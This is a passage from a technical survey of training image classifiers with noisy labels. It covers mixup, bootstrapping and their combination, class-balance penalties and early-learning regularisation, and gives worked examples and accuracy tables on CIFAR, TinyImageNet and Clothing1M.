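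The sum's shape is easiest to see if all μₖ are equal and the weights start at zero. With u = e^(−ημt), which falls from 1 to 0 during training, the sum has the form Su² + N(1 − u)², where S measures the signal and N the noise. Its minimum is SN/(S + N), at u = N/(S + N), which is always below the sum's final value of N. With S = 9 and N = 3, the sum falls from 9 to 2.25 and then climbs to 3. With more noise, the minimum comes earlier in training.

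An upper bound on the error can rise without the error itself rising, and the analysis uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. However, a small simulation with 20 training examples supports the analysis. The test error fell and then rose under mixup, while it levelled off under standard training. The rise came sooner when λ was fixed at one half than when it was random. Mixup still did better than standard training.

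The bound depends only on the size of Z, so it should also apply when annotators' mistakes add to the errors from mixing. The bound would then start to rise sooner, which fits the larger losses after the peak at higher noise levels.

### Long runs

Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained real networks far beyond the usual length, with α = 1 and no added noise. On CIFAR-10, without other data augmentation, a ResNet-18 trained with mixup began to lose test accuracy after about 200 passes and was still losing it at 1,600. Accuracy under standard training kept improving and overtook mixup's after about 400 passes. Mixup's accuracy also declined for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On the full SVHN set, long standard training lowered accuracy as well.

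The decline began earlier when the researchers used only 30% of the training images. Random crops and flips delayed it considerably, even when they trained on just 10% of CIFAR-10 for up to 7,000 passes. They interpret augmentation as extra clean data.

The 24.9-point drop at 80% noise in the 2019 rerun probably comes mainly from the wrong labels in the dataset, with little of it due to this kind of over-training. Arazo and colleagues' mixup network, trained on the same 300-pass schedule with crops and flips but no added noise, peaked at 95.3% and ended at 95.2%.

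### Returning to standard training

If mixup helps early and hurts late, one remedy is to turn it off partway through training. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that switching back to standard training at the right time avoided the decline on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Switching too early brought no gain, and switching too late left some of the damage.

Zou and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why mixup helps most early in training. In their model, each class has a common feature and a rare one, such as brown and black coats in cows. Standard training learns the common feature but fits the rare images by memorising their random details. Mixup blends rare images with common ones, so learning the common feature quickly also helps the network learn the rare one. In their experiments, stopping mixup partway through training matched or beat using it throughout.

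In *Mixup Without Hesitation* (2021), Yu, Wang and Wu compared mixup schedules on CIFAR-100 over 100 passes. Accuracy was 74.2% without mixup, 75.3% with mixup throughout, 75.9% with mixup in the first half only and 72.5% with mixup in the second half only. Adding 25 passes of standard training after a full mixup run lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 95.3%. In *Data Augmentation Revisited* (2019), by contrast, adding 50 passes of standard training after 400 passes with AutoAugment, which applies strong image transformations instead of blending images, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.3% to 80.1%.

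All of these experiments used the datasets' ordinary labels. When Liu, Wang and colleagues turned mixup off, the gradient quickly fell to zero because the network already fitted the original images, which made the switch safe. Wrong labels remove this condition. With 80% noise, most of the original labels disagree with what the network has learned.

Suppose that, at the switch, the network gives every training image's true class a probability of 0.8 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine classes. The difference between prediction and target on the labelled class is then 0.2 for a clean example and 0.98 for a mislabelled one. With 72% of the labels wrong, mislabelled examples supply about 93% of the total pull toward the given labels. The learning rate is also low at this stage, and standard training memorises wrong labels under these conditions.

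This can happen quickly. Without mixup at 80% noise, Arazo and colleagues' network lost more than 40 points after its peak in a run of 120 passes. A few final passes without mixup might do little damage, but someone without clean data could not tell when to stop. With many wrong labels, it is safer to keep mixup on until the end, unless another method keeps the wrong labels out of the loss.

Starting with standard training is less risky because networks learn the true classes first. Zhang and colleagues trained this way for the first five of 30 passes on recordings of spoken commands, to speed up learning. *Model-agnostic Approaches to Handling Noisy Labels When Training Sound Event Classifiers* (2019) also tests such a warm-up, on sound clips with real label errors. The warm-up should be short, because mixup did poorly when Yu and colleagues used it only in the second half of training.

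### Choosing the mixup strength

The best α ranges from 0.1–0.4 on ImageNet to 8–32 on CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels. A larger α makes wrong labels harder to memorise but may make the network underfit.

This underfitting appears first in small networks. On the spoken commands, mixup with α = 0.2 raised the test error of the small LeNet from 10.3% to 11.3% but lowered that of the larger VGG-11 from 4.6% to 3.4%. Mixup also helps more when training is longer. At the same α, it improved a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 0.2 points in 90 passes and 1.5 points in 200. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) uses this α too and extends training from 120 to 200 passes for this reason. With wrong labels, however, the extra passes that reduce underfitting also give the network more time to memorise the errors.

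Strong mixup can reduce accuracy when the labels are clean. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, Arazo and colleagues' mixup, for which they give α = 32, reached a best accuracy of 74.8%, compared with 76.1% for standard training. Zhang and colleagues had raised accuracy from 74.4% to 78.9% with α = 1.

Weak mixup offers little protection against heavy label noise. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SelectMix*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same 200-pass schedule as Zhang and colleagues. With 40% of the labels wrong, ordinary mixup ended at 69.5% accuracy, far below the 87.3% that Zhang and colleagues reached with 45% wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues do not state α for this baseline, but they used α = 1 for their own method. A smaller α in the baseline would explain the gap. If so, when mixup fails depends on other settings as well as the schedule.

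### Measuring what the network retains

As the previous section noted, substantial memorisation remains even at α = 10. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, published in July 2026, Becker, Konrad and colleagues gave each CIFAR-100 image one of 10,000 random labels, fixed throughout training. A single extra layer learned to predict these labels from the network's last internal representation. Training this layer did not change the rest of the network, so the layer's accuracy measures how much image-specific information the network stores while learning the ordinary classes.

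They trained a WideResNet-16-4 with mixup applied to the images, the class labels and the random labels, then measured its accuracy on the unmixed images without further training.

This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 test, in which mixup networks matched only about 15% of the random labels. The extra layer detects whether the network stores enough information to identify an image, while the CIFAR-10 test measures whether the network's class predictions follow a wrong label. The stored information could still make wrong labels easier to fit later, for example if training returns to the standard method. Becker and colleagues did not test this with mixup.

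### Choosing the partners

Mixup normally picks partners at random, so it spreads wrong labels as readily as right ones. SelectMix tries to avoid this. It first divides the training set into K parts and predicts the class of each image with a network trained on the other parts, which cannot have memorised that image's label. If the prediction matches the given label, the method trains on the image unblended. Otherwise it blends the image with a partner that it considers reliable and sets the target to

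λ × (given label) + (1 − λ) × (predicted class)

The paper's overview draws the mixup partner from the predicted class, but its formal description draws it from the class of the given label. In the overview's version, mixup pairs a chicken labelled "dog" but predicted as "chicken" with another chicken, and the target has the same form as in hard bootstrapping, with a random weight w = 1 − λ on the prediction.

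Liu, Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary mixup and with mixup that replaces every label with the cross-validated prediction. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the noise level is the share of labels that are actually wrong. Each cell shows the best accuracy, followed by the average over the last ten passes.

| Noise | Mixup | Mixup on predicted labels | SelectMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 91.6% / 87.0% | 92.2% / 91.9% | 92.6% / 92.5% |
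| 40% symmetric | 84.4% / 69.5% | 90.0% / 89.9% | 91.3% / 91.0% |
| 60% symmetric | 80.2% / 48.0% | 84.7% / 84.0% | 86.2% / 85.3% |
| 80% symmetric | 56.9% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 38.4% | 44.4% / 42.1% |
| 40% asymmetric | 89.3% / 81.9% | 91.0% / 90.7% | 91.5% / 91.1% |

SelectMix nearly closes the gap between best and last accuracy. Most of the gain comes from the predicted labels, since ordinary mixup on those labels is within four points of SelectMix in every setting. The paper's opening claim that mixup scores 12 points below standard training at 40% symmetric noise contradicts its own results, where standard training had a best accuracy of 83.0% and a last accuracy of 64.9%, both lower than mixup's.

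SelectMix also beat mixup on real labelling errors. On a version of CIFAR-10 with human labels, about 40% of them wrong, SelectMix ended at 90.2% accuracy and mixup at 68.3%. On Clothing1M, the figures were 68.7% and 64.2%. On the human labels, SelectMix worked best with α = 1 and ended 1.6 points lower with α = 4, so strong mixing seems less useful once the targets are partly corrected.

Cross-validation requires training K extra networks before the final one. It also fails when the predictions are poor. At 80% noise, standard training peaked at only 31.8% accuracy, and SelectMix's best accuracy was 12.5 points below that of ordinary mixup, although SelectMix kept more of its best accuracy to the end of training.

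## Combining hard bootstrapping with mixup

SelectMix corrects suspect labels before mixing them, but this requires training several extra networks. In 2019, Arazo and colleagues had already combined label correction and mixup in a single network by putting dynamic bootstrapping inside the mixup loss. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, they reported a final accuracy of 86.6% for the combination, compared with 46.7% for mixup alone (on the long schedule discussed in the previous section) and 64.2% for dynamic hard bootstrapping alone.

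### The joint loss

Take two training images xᵢ and xⱼ with given labels yᵢ and yⱼ. Let zᵢ and zⱼ be the one-hot vectors of the classes that the network predicts for the two original images, and wᵢ and wⱼ their prediction weights. The corrected label of the first image is its hard bootstrapping target,

tᵢ = (1 − wᵢ) yᵢ + wᵢ zᵢ

and tⱼ has the same form. If p̃ stands for the probabilities that the network assigns to the mixed image λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, the joint loss is

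L = −λ Σₖ tᵢₖ log p̃ₖ − (1 − λ) Σₖ tⱼₖ log p̃ₖ

This loss equals the cross-entropy between p̃ and the mixed target λtᵢ + (1 − λ)tⱼ. It reduces to the ordinary mixup loss when both bootstrapping weights are zero, and to dynamic hard bootstrapping when λ = 1. Arazo and colleagues draw λ from a Beta(32, 32) distribution, so most values are close to 0.5.

Each training step first runs the network on two unmixed images and records the highest-ranked class for each. The mixture model fitted to the losses after the previous epoch gives each image's w, which is used with the predicted class to correct the label. The step then mixes the two images and their corrected labels in the same proportions, runs the network on the mixed image, and takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy.

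Suppose the first image shows a dog, its label is "cat", the network predicts "dog" and w is 0.9. Its corrected label is 0.1 cat and 0.9 dog. The second image is a ship that is labelled and classified correctly, so its corrected label is "ship" for any w. Mixing the two equally gives the target 0.05 cat, 0.45 dog and 0.5 ship.

| Method | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
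| Mixup with a fixed w of 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mixup with w = 0.9 for the dog | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The network has to process the original images separately because its prediction for the blend doesn't show which class belongs to which image. If it predicts half dog and half ship, neither class can be assigned to a particular image. This extra forward pass needs no gradients, so the combination takes more computation than mixup but less than training two networks, as DivideMix does.

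### How each method helps the other

Dynamic bootstrapping stops correcting a label once the network has fitted it. Mixup slows the fitting, so the predictions and losses stay informative for longer. Arazo and colleagues could therefore begin bootstrapping after 105 epochs instead of 30, which gave the network more time to learn the classes before its predictions were used as labels.

The losses still separated mislabelled images from clean ones well. The area under the curve exceeded 0.98 at 20%, 50% and 80% noise, and it rose as training went on.

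Bootstrapping in turn corrects labels that mixup would only dilute. At 80% noise, mixup leaves 72% of the target weight on wrong labels. Suppose the network predicts the true class for 70% of the mislabelled images when bootstrapping begins, which is close to the best test accuracy of mixup alone at this noise level. If w is 1 for every mislabelled image and 0 for every clean one, the share of wrong labels falls to 0.72 × 0.3 ≈ 22%. The share of pairs in which both labels are wrong falls from 52% to about 5%.

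Mixing also changes the effect of soft bootstrapping, which on unmixed images with a fixed target only scales down the standard gradient (to zero when w = 1). In the joint loss, the targets come from the original images and the gradient from the blend. With w = 1 for both images, the gradient on the scores is

p̃ − [λpᵢ + (1 − λ)pⱼ]

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the predicted probabilities for the originals. This is zero only if the prediction for the blend equals the blend of the two predictions. The network therefore still learns from images whose labels it distrusts, by making its predictions consistent between them. At 80% noise, soft dynamic bootstrapping ended at 27.8% without mixup and 74.1% with it, although the two runs used different schedules.

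### Mixup against confirmation bias

In a pseudo-labelling study posted in August 2019, Arazo and colleagues measured how much mixup limits confirmation bias. They kept the labels of only some training images and labelled the rest with the network's predicted probabilities, which they updated after every epoch. This tests the predictions more harshly than learning with noisy labels, where every image has a given label.

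With 500 labelled images and batches of 100 images, each batch contains only about one labelled image. The researchers therefore also tried putting at least 16 labelled images in every batch. The table gives errors on held-out images, in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 52.4 | 11.4 | 48.5 |
| No mixup, 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 | 46.6 |
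| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 | 41.8 |
| Mixup, 16 labelled images per batch | 13.7 | 6.9 | 38.8 |

Mixup cuts the CIFAR-10 error by more than a third in both settings. With 500 labels, the error is still 32%, and the network needs a steady supply of correct labels to get below 14%.

To check that this came from less confirmation bias, they tracked the network's confidence in its wrong predictions. For every misclassified image, they computed the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the classes and the predicted probabilities, then averaged the results. With ten classes, the measure is 2.30 for a network that gives every class equal probability, 4.06 for one that puts 0.9 on a wrong class and splits the rest evenly, and 6.12 if the wrong class gets 0.99. The measure rose sharply during training without mixup and stayed lower with mixup.

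Stronger mixing (a larger α) reduced the error up to a point. With 500 labels, 16 of them in each batch, the error was 23.2% at α = 0.1, 13.7% at α = 1, 10.6% at α = 4 and 11.0% at α = 8. With dropout and random colour changes added, α = 4 was hardly better than α = 1 (8.5% against 8.8%), so these regularisers seem to have partly the same effect as stronger mixing. The protection also depends on the network. On a Wide ResNet-28-2, which has fewer weights, the same method had an error of 29.5% with 500 labels, which a little dropout reduced to 14.1%.

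In *Dist-PU*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect when training a network to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 when only 1,000 vehicles were labelled. With mixup, the network made fewer wrong predictions on the training images and was generally less confident in the wrong ones it did make. *ADAPT* (2025) uses mixup for the same purpose in a malware detector that trains on its own confident predictions as malware changes over time.

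Mixup can also spread errors when too many predictions are wrong. In *CalibrateMix*, Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added random mixing to FixMatch, a method that trains on unlabelled images whose predicted class has a high probability. On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered the error from 29.9% to 27.2% with 25 labels per class, but raised it from 44.5% to 50.5% with 4. They attribute the increase to pairs in which both predicted labels are wrong, which are common under random pairing when labels are scarce.

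A warm-up makes a large difference here. In one test, adding mixup to SoftMatch, a related method, with 4 labels per class gave an error of 41.5% when mixing began after about 100 passes and 87.0% when it began at the start of training. The error without mixup was 37.1%. The 105-pass warm-up in the joint method probably matters for the same reason, though it uses mixup with the given labels rather than leaving mixup out.

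### Adding the parts one at a time

Arazo and colleagues also ran the joint method with parts removed, which gives an estimate of what each part contributes at 80% label noise on CIFAR-10. All five runs in the table lasted 300 epochs.

| Method | Last accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.3% |
| Static bootstrapping | 26.8% |
| Mixup | 46.7% |
| Mixup with static bootstrapping (w = 0.2) | 74.6% |
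| Mixup with dynamic hard bootstrapping | 86.6% |

Static bootstrapping adds half a point to standard training and 27.9 points to mixup. If the two methods acted independently, the combination would have ended near 47%.

The one-half threshold may explain this. Bootstrapping with w = 0.2 stops working on an image once the network ranks the wrong label first. This happens to far fewer images under mixup, so a small w keeps working for most of training. As long as the predictions are right, bootstrapping raises the average target weight on the true class from 28% to 42% and lowers the weight on each other class from 8% to 6.4%. That makes the shared pattern easier to learn, which improves the predictions.

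Estimating w for each image, which can remove almost all of the target weight from a wrong label, adds another 12 points.

The sizes of these contributions are less certain than the table suggests. The joint method has an extra loss term, described below, that keeps the network from predicting one class for everything. Arazo and colleagues do not state whether they kept this term in the 74.6% run. It may account for some of the 27.9 points if they kept it, or some of the last 12 if they removed it.

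The table omits dynamic bootstrapping alone because its 64.2% comes from a run of 120 passes with a warm-up of 30. The 22.4-point difference between it and the joint method therefore reflects both mixup and the change in schedule. A longer run without mixup would have given the network more time to memorise the noisy labels, so the gain on equal schedules could be larger.

The parts of a later method depend on each other in the same way, although it uses strong augmentation in place of mixup. In *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2023), Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained on blends of the given label and the prediction, with w estimated from each image's loss. Their strong augmentation distorts each training image and masks out part of it. They computed the losses and predictions on images with only light changes, much as the joint method computes them on unmixed images.

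Chen and colleagues' method ended at 94.2% accuracy with 80% noise. Accuracy fell to 36.5% without strong augmentation and to 43.4% with w fixed at one half. The fixed-weight version peaked at 88.0% before memorising the wrong labels. Strong augmentation seems to support a fixed weight less well than mixup does, perhaps because each distorted picture still appears alone with its label. The two methods also differ in other ways, including that theirs uses two networks.

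### Results at other noise levels

The next table compares mixup with the joint method on both datasets. Each cell gives the best accuracy, then the last.

| Noise level | CIFAR-10, mixup | CIFAR-10, joint soft | CIFAR-10, joint hard | CIFAR-100, mixup | CIFAR-100, joint hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% / 95.2% | 93.3% / 93.0% | 93.6% / 93.4% | 74.8% / 74.4% | 70.3% / 66.2% |
| 20% | 95.6% / 92.3% | 93.5% / 93.1% | 94.0% / 93.8% | 67.8% / 66.0% | 68.7% / 68.5% |
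| 50% | 87.1% / 77.6% | 89.7% / 89.3% | 92.0% / 91.9% | 57.3% / 46.6% | 61.7% / 58.8% |
| 80% | 71.6% / 46.7% | 77.3% / 74.1% | 86.8% / 86.6% | 30.8% / 17.6% | 48.2% / 47.6% |

With hard predictions, the joint method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by at most 0.2 points after its peak, so someone without clean data could train to the end. The joint method's advantage over mixup grows with the noise level. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, mixup has higher peak accuracy, but the joint method has higher final accuracy.

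With clean labels, the joint method does worse than both mixup and standard training. On CIFAR-10, its best accuracy is 93.6%, against 95.3% for mixup and 94.7% for standard training. On CIFAR-100, its final accuracy is 66.2%, almost ten points below standard training. As with dynamic bootstrapping alone, wrong predictions replace some of the right labels. A network makes more mistakes with a hundred classes than with ten, which would explain the larger drop on CIFAR-100.

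Hard predictions beat soft ones at every noise level, by 12.5 points of final accuracy at 80% noise. Mixup makes a network less confident, so even when the network ranks the true class first, a soft target may give that class only half of the weight, while a hard target gives it all. At lower noise levels the network is more confident and the two versions reach similar accuracy.

### Collapse to one class

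At high noise levels, most of the targets come from the network's own predictions, and the network can match these most easily by always predicting the same class. If it classifies every image as a ship and w is always 1, every corrected label is "ship". Mixing two of these labels still gives "ship", so the loss is zero. Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018) describe this trivial solution in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* for their own method, which replaces all the given labels with predictions.

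In the joint loss, images with a low w keep their given labels, which works against a collapse. But the estimates of w would depend on the network's predictions. Once the network predicts "ship" for every image, those labelled "ship" have a small loss and all others a large one. The mixture model would then classify the "ship" labels as clean and the rest as wrong, so the corrected labels would all become "ship".

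Arazo and colleagues prevent this with a term from Tanaka and colleagues that penalises an uneven use of the classes:

R = Σ_c π_c log(π_c / p̄_c)

Here π_c is the expected share of class c, which is one tenth for each class of CIFAR-10, and p̄_c is the average probability that the network gives class c over the batch. R is zero when the averages match the expected shares. If the average probability is 0.19 for "ship" and 0.09 for each other class, R is 0.03. If it is 0.99 for "ship" and the other classes share the rest equally, R is 3.8. The penalty grows without limit as the average probability of any class approaches zero. Arazo and colleagues add R to the loss with a weight of 1.

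In their pseudo-labelling study, Arazo and colleagues got an error of 6.9% with 4,000 labelled images, whether the weight on R was 0.1 or 0.8. With 500 labelled images, the error was 29.6% at a weight of 0.1 and 13.7% at 0.8. These results indicate that R is most useful when correct labels are scarce, which is also when a collapse is most likely. Chen and colleagues similarly give it a weight of 2 at moderate noise and 10 at 90% noise.

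R needs the true share of each class, which someone with noisy labels may not know. It also assumes that each batch resembles the whole dataset. Tanaka and colleagues warn that this approximation fails with many classes or classes of very unequal size. In a batch of 128 images from a hundred equally common classes, a given class is absent about 28% of the time, but R still pushes the network to give it 1% of the total probability.

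R also doesn't rule out every useless solution, because a network that gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image has R = 0. When Tanaka and colleagues use soft labels, they therefore add an entropy penalty, which pushes each prediction towards a single class. Hard labels don't need this penalty because each one is already a single class. In their tests with the penalty, soft labels worked better than hard ones, the opposite of the result with the joint loss, which has no such penalty.

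Mixup and this kind of constraint also work together in the vehicle task. Zhao and colleagues used a loss that matches the average prediction to the known share of vehicles, and adding mixup raised accuracy from 89.3% to 91.6%. Mixup improved a simple baseline almost as much (84.9% to 87.0%), but it added only 0.2 points when combined with an entropy penalty and no constraint on the class shares. An entropy penalty also makes the network more confident in its mistakes, and mixup's benefit may have gone toward offsetting that.

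### Failure at 90% noise

The class-balance term is not enough at 90% label noise. On CIFAR-10, the joint method's accuracy peaked at 40.8% and ended at 9.9%, which is no better than guessing. Mixup alone did better, peaking at 52.2% and ending at 43.9%.

At this level, 81% of the labels are wrong. Since mixup alone never gets much above 50% accuracy, about half of the predictions are wrong when bootstrapping starts. There are also few clean images, and nine out of ten pairs that include one also include a mislabelled image. An equal blend then gives the mislabelled image as much influence as the clean one.

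Arazo and colleagues proposed two changes. The first weights the images by how likely their labels are to be right. With cᵢ = 1 − wᵢ, the estimated probability that label i is correct, the mixed image becomes

x̃ = [cᵢ / (cᵢ + cⱼ)] xᵢ + [cⱼ / (cᵢ + cⱼ)] xⱼ

The dog labelled "cat" has a c of 0.1. If the ship has a c of 0.9, the mixed picture is 90% ship and 10% dog. The target doesn't change, so the network still has to give "dog" 0.45 even though the dog is barely visible. Arazo and colleagues keep the extra label because it acts as a regulariser. Two images with the same c mix equally, as in ordinary mixup.

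They expect two mislabelled images to mix about equally too, but this isn't guaranteed. If the weights w are 0.9 and 0.99, the values of c are 0.1 and 0.01, and the first image makes up 91% of the blend.

The other change moves gradually from soft to hard predictions. A hard label can change completely when two classes with nearly equal probabilities swap rank, and at high noise these changes make the loss fluctuate widely. Arazo and colleagues divide the network's scores by a temperature τ before the softmax, and lower τ in equal steps from 1 to 0.001 by pass 200. If three classes have ordinary soft probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at τ = 1, these become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at τ = 0.5, and the top class has more than 0.99 at τ = 0.1. The predictions therefore become hard only after they have had time to improve.

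The table gives best and last accuracy on CIFAR-10. The right-hand column includes both changes.

| Noise level | Joint hard | With weighted images | With weighted images, soft to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 89.6% / 89.6% | 86.6% / 85.2% | 84.6% / 80.8% |
| 80% | 86.8% / 86.6% | 83.2% / 80.5% | 82.4% / 77.8% |
| 85% | 71.6% / 71.4% | 79.4% / 77.3% | 79.1% / 73.9% |
| 90% | 40.8% / 9.9% | 56.7% / 50.0% | 69.1% / 68.7% |

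With both changes, the method reaches a final accuracy of 68.7% at 90% noise, compared with the 58.0% that Tanaka and colleagues had reported. The changes reduce accuracy at 80% noise and below, where predictions are good enough for the original version. Which version is better therefore depends on the noise level, which is usually unknown. On CIFAR-100 at 90% noise, the original version peaked at 12.5% and the version with both changes at 24.3%.

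How a paper counts noise matters a good deal here. When Arazo and colleagues excluded the true class from the random draw, 80% noise meant that 80% of the labels were wrong, almost the same as the 81% at 90% noise in the table. At that noise level, the original version reached only 46.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the version with both changes reached 74.1%.

Later methods do much better at 90% noise, partly by reducing wrong corrections. Chen and colleagues tracked DivideMix during training at this noise level and found that it fitted few of the wrong labels but replaced many of them with other wrong classes. Their method, which uses strong augmentation and two networks that supply each other's weights, reached 92.8% accuracy, against 76.0% for DivideMix. With one network it peaked at 82.8%.

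They also replaced each blended target with the given label if it was more likely right than wrong, and with the prediction otherwise. At 80% noise this made almost no difference. At 90%, accuracy peaked at 73.8% and then fell to 23.9%, because in some rounds the mixture model classified more than 95% of the labels as clean. Blending limits the damage when an estimate is badly wrong, as does the gradual move from soft to hard predictions.

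*XMix* (2026) addresses the poor early predictions by taking labels for suspect images from their nearest neighbours. It finds these neighbours in a representation learned without labels, so label noise cannot distort the measure of similarity. Early in training on CIFAR-10, the resulting labels were more accurate than the classifiers' own predictions at every level of symmetric noise tested.

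## Results under different kinds of label noise

The joint method's 86.6% comes from small photographs in ten classes whose labels were corrupted at random. Arazo and colleagues also tested the method with the stricter way of counting noise, on a dataset with 200 classes, and on real labelling errors. Its advantage over simpler training varied widely.

### The joint method beyond its main tests

When the random draw excludes the true class, the noise level equals the share of wrong labels. The table gives the joint method's accuracy under this convention. The "extreme-noise version" includes the two changes made for 90% noise, which are weighting the images and moving from soft to hard predictions.

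| Labels wrong | CIFAR-10, basic | CIFAR-10, extreme-noise version | CIFAR-100, basic | CIFAR-100, extreme-noise version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 70.0% | 73.7% |
| 40% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| 60% | 90.3% | 86.1% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| 80% | 46.3% | 74.1% | 45.5% | 39.5% |

At 80% noise, the stricter convention lowers the basic version's accuracy by about 40 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than three on CIFAR-100 (48.2% to 45.5%). With a hundred classes, a random draw rarely picks the true label, so the two conventions mislabel almost the same share of examples, 79.2% and 80%.

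Which of the two versions is better also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 the extreme-noise version is better only at 80% noise, while on CIFAR-100 it is better up to 60% and worse at 80%. This leaves little basis for choosing a version for a new dataset.

TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels. Arazo and colleagues kept the network and all settings from their CIFAR experiments. Each cell gives the best accuracy, then the final accuracy.

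| Noise level | Mixup | Joint, basic | Joint, extreme-noise version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% / 49.4% | 51.8% / 51.6% | 60.0% / 59.8% |
| 50% | 41.7% / 31.1% | 44.4% / 43.6% | 50.4% / 50.0% |
| 80% | 18.9% / 8.7% | 18.3% / 17.7% | 24.4% / 19.6% |

The basic version's peak accuracy is below mixup's at 20% and 80% noise, but its final accuracy is always higher. The extreme-noise version does best throughout, probably because a network learning 200 classes is still often wrong when bootstrapping starts, so it benefits from softer targets at first.

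On Clothing1M the gain was small. Arazo and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with just over 69% for standard training and 72.2% for the relabelling method of Tanaka and colleagues. Arazo and colleagues suspected that their settings were not the best ones, but they also pointed to the label errors, which are mostly between garments that look alike.

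### Errors between similar classes

Suppose annotators label 40% of the deer in a dataset as horses. A network that has learned only the average pattern gives a deer a probability of 0.6 for "deer" and 0.4 for "horse". The loss is then 0.51 for a deer with the right label and 0.92 for one with the wrong label. Under 40% symmetric noise, where the randomly drawn label can also be the true class, the probabilities would be 0.64 for the true class and 0.04 for each other class. The losses would be 0.45 for a right label and 3.22 for a wrong one.

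The gap between the groups is therefore 0.4 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. Ordinary differences between photographs can easily hide a gap of 0.4, so the mixture model cannot give each image a reliable w. The network may also put more than half of the probability on "horse" for a deer that looks slightly like one. If that deer is mislabelled "horse", its label looks clean, and if it is correctly labelled "deer", bootstrapping pushes its target towards "horse".

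Mixup does not help much either. It makes it hard to memorise a wrong label attached to a single picture, but here about 2,000 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 deer are mislabelled as horses. The network can learn that pattern from blends as well as from whole pictures. In an equal blend of a deer and a correctly labelled ship, the average target is 0.5 ship, 0.3 deer and 0.2 horse. The target for deer is still only 1.5 times the target for horse, the same ratio as without mixing. Under symmetric noise, it would be sixteen times the target for each wrong class.

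Label errors that depend on the input can do more harm than errors that don't, even at a lower noise level. If annotators label 20% of the deer "horse", and all these errors fall in the quarter of the pictures where the antlers are hidden, then four in five of those pictures are mislabelled. The network learns the wrong label for them from the start, so bootstrapping never has a correct early prediction to use.

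On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, Li and colleagues found that standard training peaked at 85.0% accuracy and ended at 72.3%, while the joint method peaked at 87.4% and ended at 86.3%. The joint method still prevented most of the late decline, but it raised the peak by only 2.4 points, compared with 12 points at 50% symmetric noise. Tanaka and colleagues' method did better here, with a peak of 88.9%, although the joint method easily beats it at 90% symmetric noise. Liu, Li and colleagues found that mixup alone raised the peak from 87.3% with standard training to 89.3%, and the final accuracy from 80.5% to 81.9%.

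### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues, whose account of early learning opened this subject, used it in 2020 to build a different correction. They leave the label alone and add a term to the loss that rewards agreement with the network's own past predictions:

L = (cross-entropy with y) + κ log(1 − Σₖ pₖ tₖ)

Here t is a running average of the network's predictions for that image, updated as t ← m t + (1 − m) p, and κ sets the strength of the term. In *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data*, Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues (2021) report κ = 3 and m = 0.7 for CIFAR-10, and κ = 7 and m = 0.9 for CIFAR-100.

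Write s for the sum Σₖ pₖ tₖ, which is large when prediction and average agree. The gradient on the score of class k is

pₖ − yₖ + κ pₖ (s − tₖ) / (1 − s)

The last part is negative for the class with the largest value in t, so in gradient descent it raises that class's score whatever the label. For example, if p and t are both 0.9 chicken and 0.1 dog for a picture of a chicken, then s is 0.82, and with κ = 3 the last part is −1.2 for chicken and +1.2 for dog. The table compares the gradient on the chicken score, where a negative value means that training raises the score.

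| Label | Standard training | Hard bootstrapping, w = 0.8 | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" (wrong) | +0.90 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| "Chicken" (right) | −0.10 | −0.10 | −1.30 |

Hard bootstrapping only weakens the pull of the wrong label, whereas the new term reverses it. The new term also strengthens the pull of the correct label on clean examples, which bootstrapping leaves unchanged. As the network becomes certain of a clean example, the gradient on the chicken score therefore approaches −1.5 instead of zero.

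The running average matters because it retains earlier predictions. If t always matched the current prediction, the network would end up fitting the wrong label once the probability of "dog" rose above 0.25. If t stayed fixed at 0.9 and 0.1, training would bring the probability of "dog" back to about 0.06 from any higher value. The real average falls between these two cases, and Liu and colleagues found it more effective than the current prediction. However, the method shares bootstrapping's main weakness. If the label "dog" had been right and the network mistaken, the gradients would be the same and the mistake would grow.

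The published comparison used a ResNet-34 and methods that change only the loss:

| Data | Noise | Standard training | Static bootstrapping | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% symmetric | 53.8% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% asymmetric | 80.1% | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% symmetric | 18.1% | 21.6% | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% asymmetric | 42.7% | 45.1% | 73.3% |

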